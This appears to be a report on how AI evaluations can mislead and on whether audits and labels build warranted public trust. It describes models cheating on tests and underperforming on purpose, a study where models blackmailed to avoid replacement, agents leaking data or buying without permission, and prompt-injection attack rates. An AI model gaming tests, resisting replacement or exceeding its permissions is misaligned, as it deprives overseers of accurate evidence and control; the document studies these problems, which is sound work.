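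A developer can improve a score by training on the test itself, or on something very similar. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used in its internal tests of prompt injection. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the indirect attacks. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 3 percent, while Gray Swan estimated 8.5 percent for its own attacks. The two sets of attacks differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training, but the outside figure is the safer guide. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since half the prompts in another of its jailbreak tests come from an attacker that it kept out of training.

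Tests of ability show a similar pattern. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on public tests and on two that developers could not easily have trained on:

| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| Fixing software bugs | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| Translating programs into another language | No | 44% | 60% |
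| Abstract reasoning | Mostly not | 46% | 63% |

Either training on the public questions or a real weakness in the skills the private tests measure would produce this pattern. CAISI doesn't accuse DeepSeek of wrongdoing.

A model may also find the answers during a test. NIST describes how Scale AI caught models looking up answers online. When it blocked the site that hosted many of the questions, their performance fell by about 15 percent. All five models that AISI checked tried to cheat in its hacking tests, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating also badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking models about their cheating doesn't help much. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, they described what they had done as wrong less than half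 the time. AISI therefore reads the records by hand before it publishes a score, which takes time that testers don't always have.

### Choosing what to show

The best measured case of selective reporting also concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek's figures may all be accurate, but they made the model look six months more advanced than CAISI's did.

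Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, where a careless agent could leak data or buy things without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol did something harmful in 18.8 percent of cases, but in only 8.0 percent when it had the instructions customers get by default, which tell it when to ask for approval. OpenAI published both rates, but a developer that wanted to look good could truthfully report only the lower one, and a critic could report only the higher one.

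Governments can hold results back too. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings were then left to "languish internally".

### Testers who don't try hard enough, or want a particular answer

A low score may only reflect poor testing. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave one leading model for hacking tasks. Its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it could match a typical earlier score with about 13 percent of the tokens, though the model itself hadn't changed. Without this work, a tester acting in good faith would have understated how dangerous the model was.

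The influence of national interest is harder to measure. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. According to the Just Security article, Britain's institute published results only on American systems until 2026, and so published none on Chinese models for more than two years.

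The DeepSeek figures could still be right. DeepSeek's weights are public, so a sceptical laboratory in another country can rerun at least the public tests. CAISI has also published findings that its minister may not have wanted. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven tests. Readers have more reason to distrust the slogans than the measurements, and the testers' choice of models and questions deserves the closest scrutiny.

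### Does a failure prove more than a pass?

A failed test does not always prove a weakness, although testers often say that it does and that a passed test proves little. The grader can be wrong, as OpenAI's was about Claude, or the task can be impossible because somebody set it up badly.

Even a real failure may depend on an artificial scenario. In an Anthropic study, models in a fictional company sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Lynch, one of the researchers, said in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team had kept closing off other options until the harmful one looked best, though the model could always have accepted its replacement. The study shows that a model can choose blackmail, but it provides almost no information about how often one would do so at work. AISI's results for Astra are more useful because AISI also varied the instructions.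 The fall from 60 attacks to 2 suggests that clear limits would prevent most, but not all, of this behaviour.

The second half of the saying fairly describes most published passes, but a tester can do several things to make a pass stronger evidence.

Testers can show that their test can find the problem. OpenAI's honeypot had caught Sol in more than half its runs, so Astra's clean record is some evidence that it doesn't have the same problem. A test that no model has ever failed might not work. Where no earlier model has the fault, testers can plant it in a copy of the model and see whether colleagues who don't know about it can find it. AISI has used this kind of exercise to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform.

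Testers should also use attacks that were not used in training, and state how much skilled effort went into them. Customers can compare a claim such as "three experts failed to break the safeguards in 40 hours each" with the seven hours in AISI's earlier test. If the model showed signs of recognising the test, testers need to report how often it did so and whether the result holds without those runs. They should repeat the main tests on the version that customers get.

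Even a pass that meets all these conditions covers only one kind of situation. Astra's honeypot result met several of them, but OpenAI still warned that it was limited evidence about other tasks. A second team, using a different test, found the attacks on outside targets. To support a claim as broad as "this model stays within its limits", a developer should therefore need passes from at least two teams that designed their tests separately, at least one of which should be free to publish a failure without the developer's consent.

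## Do these mechanisms make people trust AI, and should they?

Disclosure, audits and published tests could make people trust AI more without giving them any better reason to. Trust is worth having only when it is well placed, but most researchers have measured only whether it rises. Few have checked whether these mechanisms lead people to trust safe systems more than unsafe ones.

### What people tell pollsters

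For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked each person how willing they were to trust AI, either in general or in one use, such as healthcare. Overall, 46 percent were at least somewhat willing, with national figures ranging from 25 percent in Finland to 79 percent in Nigeria.

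The researchers also asked whether people would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had certain safeguards, and 83 percent said they would. Of the eight safeguards, the right to keep one's data out of the system ranked first, at 86 percent, and assurance by an independent third party ranked last, at 74 percent. The accounting firm KPMG, which sells audits, paid for part of the study, but university researchers ran it independently, and the low ranking of third-party assurance does little to promote KPMG's audits.

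These answers show that people like the idea of safeguards, but they don't show that safeguards raise trust. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who said safeguards would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72 to 80 percent, while the share willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 percent. People may have wanted more protection because they trusted AI less.

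Support for outside checks is even stronger in American polls. In June 2026, 89 percent of 1,690 adults agreed that AI companies should have to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). The same share wanted independent third parties to review those systems before deployment, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). These questions did not mention any drawback. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more convincing because it did, and 86 percent still supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In that poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

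Americans agree much less about who should do the checking. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of AI models, 30 percent chose the government and 14 percent Anthropic, so more than half chose neither. The government and Anthropic were in a public dispute at the time, which may have affected the answers. In a late 2025 Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations were among the top choices, and AI companies came fourth.

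Confidence in an overseer can also change for reasons unrelated to its work. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, that share rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. The presidency changed parties between the two surveys, which probably explains more of the shift than anything regulators did about AI.

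### Do certification labels raise trust?

Most experiments on assurance for AI use certification labels, which reduce an audit to a simple symbol. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments. The largest had 846 participants, recruited to be representative of the UK population. Each person rated two fictional AI systems, which either screened job and degree applications or recommended music and television series. For half of the participants, one system carried a "trustworthy AI" label, with an explanation that experts had checked the system against criteria from a European Commission advisory group.

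The label raised ratings of the system's competence and reliability from 4.27 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of its goodwill and integrity from 3.75 to 4.69. The effect was about the same for job applications as for music, so people didn't seem to demand better evidence when more was at stake.

People who had seen a labelled system trusted the next, unlabelled one less, rating its competence about 0.3 points lower than people who had seen no label did. That would be reasonable if the unlabelled system had failed an audit, but the missing label may only mean that the developer hasn't had an audit yet.

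Other researchers have found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, found that seals generally made no difference, although trust in the AI system did rise among people who trusted the issuing institution. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) lists other studies in which labels had no effect. De Almeida and colleagues may have found larger effects because they told participants that a label meant the system met established criteria for trustworthiness. An AI auditor can't count on the public receiving that explanation or trusting whoever issues the certificate.

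A label's effect may also fade with use. *Certified But Imperfect*, by the company OwnYourAI, summarizes an academic experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before trying it, people with a certified system gave it an average trust score of 3.53, compared with 3.19 among those with an uncertified one, and were slightly less vigilant. After use, the system's reliability mattered most and the certificate had no direct effect on trust.

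Experience is much less likely to correct misplaced trust in frontier models, because ordinary use won't test their safeguards against rare catastrophes. If an audit certificate makes people too confident at the start, they may stay overconfident until something goes badly wrong.

### Can people tell strong assurance from weak?

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels grading their trustworthiness from low to high. Higher grades increased people's trust in the product, their intention to use it and how much they thought it was worth. People can therefore tell a good grade from a bad one when a label shows it, but judging the audit behind the grade is much harder.

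The second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, with 232 people, shows how much presentation can matter. Some participants saw a plain label on a recruitment system, while others saw one that also listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The list raised ratings of competence by a further 0.55 points. It usefully identified the criteria but didn't describe how anyone had tested the system against them.

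How much a certificate should raise trust depends on how many unsafe models the auditor would also have passed. Suppose that 80 of 100 models are safe, and that three auditors each pass all 80 but differ in how many of the 20 unsafe models they pass:

| Auditor | Unsafe models passed | Models with a certificate | Share of certified models that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everyone | 20 | 100 | 80% |
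| Catches half of the unsafe models | 10 | 90 | 89% |
| Catches nine in ten | 2 | 82 | 98% |

Without a certificate, a reader should be 80 percent confident that a model is safe. A certificate from the strictest auditor justifies raising that to 98 percent, while one from the most lenient auditor justifies no increase. If the two certificates look the same, a reader who becomes 98 percent confident after seeing the lenient auditor's is falsely reassured.

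Neither Pfeuffer nor de Almeida and colleagues varied how strict the auditor was, so their experiments can't show whether people would notice a difference. The results from Wischnewski and colleagues aren't encouraging, because people most wanted verification but understood the seals for it least of all those studied.

People may also take a certificate to cover more than it does. Illinois audits won't assess whether a model is safe, but a headline that a developer "passed its safety audit" could easily lead readers to think someone had found its models safe. *AI Certification*, a review of certification schemes, describes a related failure, in which a company displays a certification symbol but does little of what it stands for.

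Labels might even help the least trustworthy systems most. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* describes a 2020 study in which labels increased trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness.

However, according to OwnYourAI, certification helped people using an unreliable system follow its correct advice more often. They also felt more let down by its mistakes, which lowered their trust. A certificate can therefore improve some decisions, but this experiment tested a task with right answers that the researchers could score.

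### When honesty costs trust

A developer that publishes its models' faults may end up less trusted than one that doesn't. The best measured example concerns sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them too readily. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, some of whom saw a warning about this tendency. The warning lowered several measures of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. But it barely changed how much the AI system's advice influenced people, so it gave users little protection.

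A developer with poor safety results may lose less trust by withholding them than by publishing them. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people rated products without a label about the same as products with a middling grade. If two developers have poor safety records and only one publishes its results, readers who think this way will mark that one down and assume that the other is average. If readers instead assumed the worst about developers that don't publish, all but the worst developers would gain by publishing.

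This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, since no covered developer could then benefit from saying nothing. But a disclosure requirement doesn't protect a developer that goes beyond the minimum. OpenAI published the UK institute's unflattering results for GPT-6 Astra, but a company that had never allowed such a test would have had nothing embarrassing to publish. Requiring comparable outside tests of every large developer would reduce this disadvantage, because readers could compare each company's results with its rivals'.

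It's unclear how much a model's bad results damage trust in its developer. The warning-label experiment measured trust in the AI system rather than in its developer, and Pfeuffer found that a product's grade didn't change people's opinion of the brand. Developers probably won't get much credit for good intentions, though. In the June 2026 poll, only 9 percent of Americans thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, and 43 percent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

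### Is public trust the right goal?

People who want AI to spread tend to treat distrust as a problem to solve. Gillespie and colleagues argue that public trust is central to adoption and to gaining AI's full benefits, and their survey found that people who trusted AI more also used it more. Gallup also describes trust as closely tied to adoption. Unjustified distrust can do harm, for example when a patient refuses an accurate diagnostic tool because of a frightening story about a chatbot.

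But many people use AI without trusting it. In the 47-country survey, 66 percent used AI regularly, although only 46 percent were willing to trust it. Two-thirds of employees relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Many of these people would benefit more from checking their AI tools than from trusting them.

The alternative is to aim for trust where a system deserves it and distrust where it doesn't. Scharowski sets this goal in the dissertation *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, in line with O'Neill's view of trust. Pursuing this goal may sometimes reduce adoption.

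People gain little from informed distrust if they can't act on it. A customer can stop using a chatbot, but a potential victim such as Hugging Face needs someone else who can refuse on its behalf. In the Verasight poll, 81 percent of Americans wanted the government to have the authority to block an AI system that posed a risk. Quinnipiac found that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

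However, the public can distrust developers as carelessly as it trusts them. If people suspect every developer equally, a careful company earns no more trust than a careless one. Officials with the power to block a model also need good evidence, because with poor information they could stop a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

Well-founded trust is a better goal than high trust, even for someone who mainly cares about adoption, because customers who trust a developer for good reasons are less likely to leave after the first scandal. A useful measure of well-founded trust would be how much more people trust developers with strong evidence of safety than developers with weak evidence. If an audit system raised trust in both groups by the same amount, the public would be no better at choosing between them.

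### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have tested how seeing a frontier developer's transparency report or audit affects people's trust. The label experiments used fictional recruitment software, music services and fridges. The polls measured support for audits that most respondents had never seen. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers for measuring trust separately from how well a system performs. In their own experiment, 418 people in the UK evaluated 15 cases with an AI system that classifies skin lesions. Researchers can compare trust with performance in a task like this because they know the correct diagnoses, but they can't make the same comparison for catastrophic risk because nobody knows the true chance that a frontier model will contribute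 to a catastrophe.

Researchers could test whether readers notice weak evidence. For example, they could write several audit reports with the same favourable conclusion but vary the auditor's access, the amount of redaction and who paid for the audit. Readers would then estimate the chance that the auditor had missed a serious problem. If they gave the same estimate for a three-week audit through the public interface as for a six-month audit with internal records, the reports would not be conveying how much the auditors knew.

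Such an experiment should include insurers, corporate buyers, journalists and legislative staff as well as the general public, because few people will ever read an audit report and most will hear about it from someone who has.
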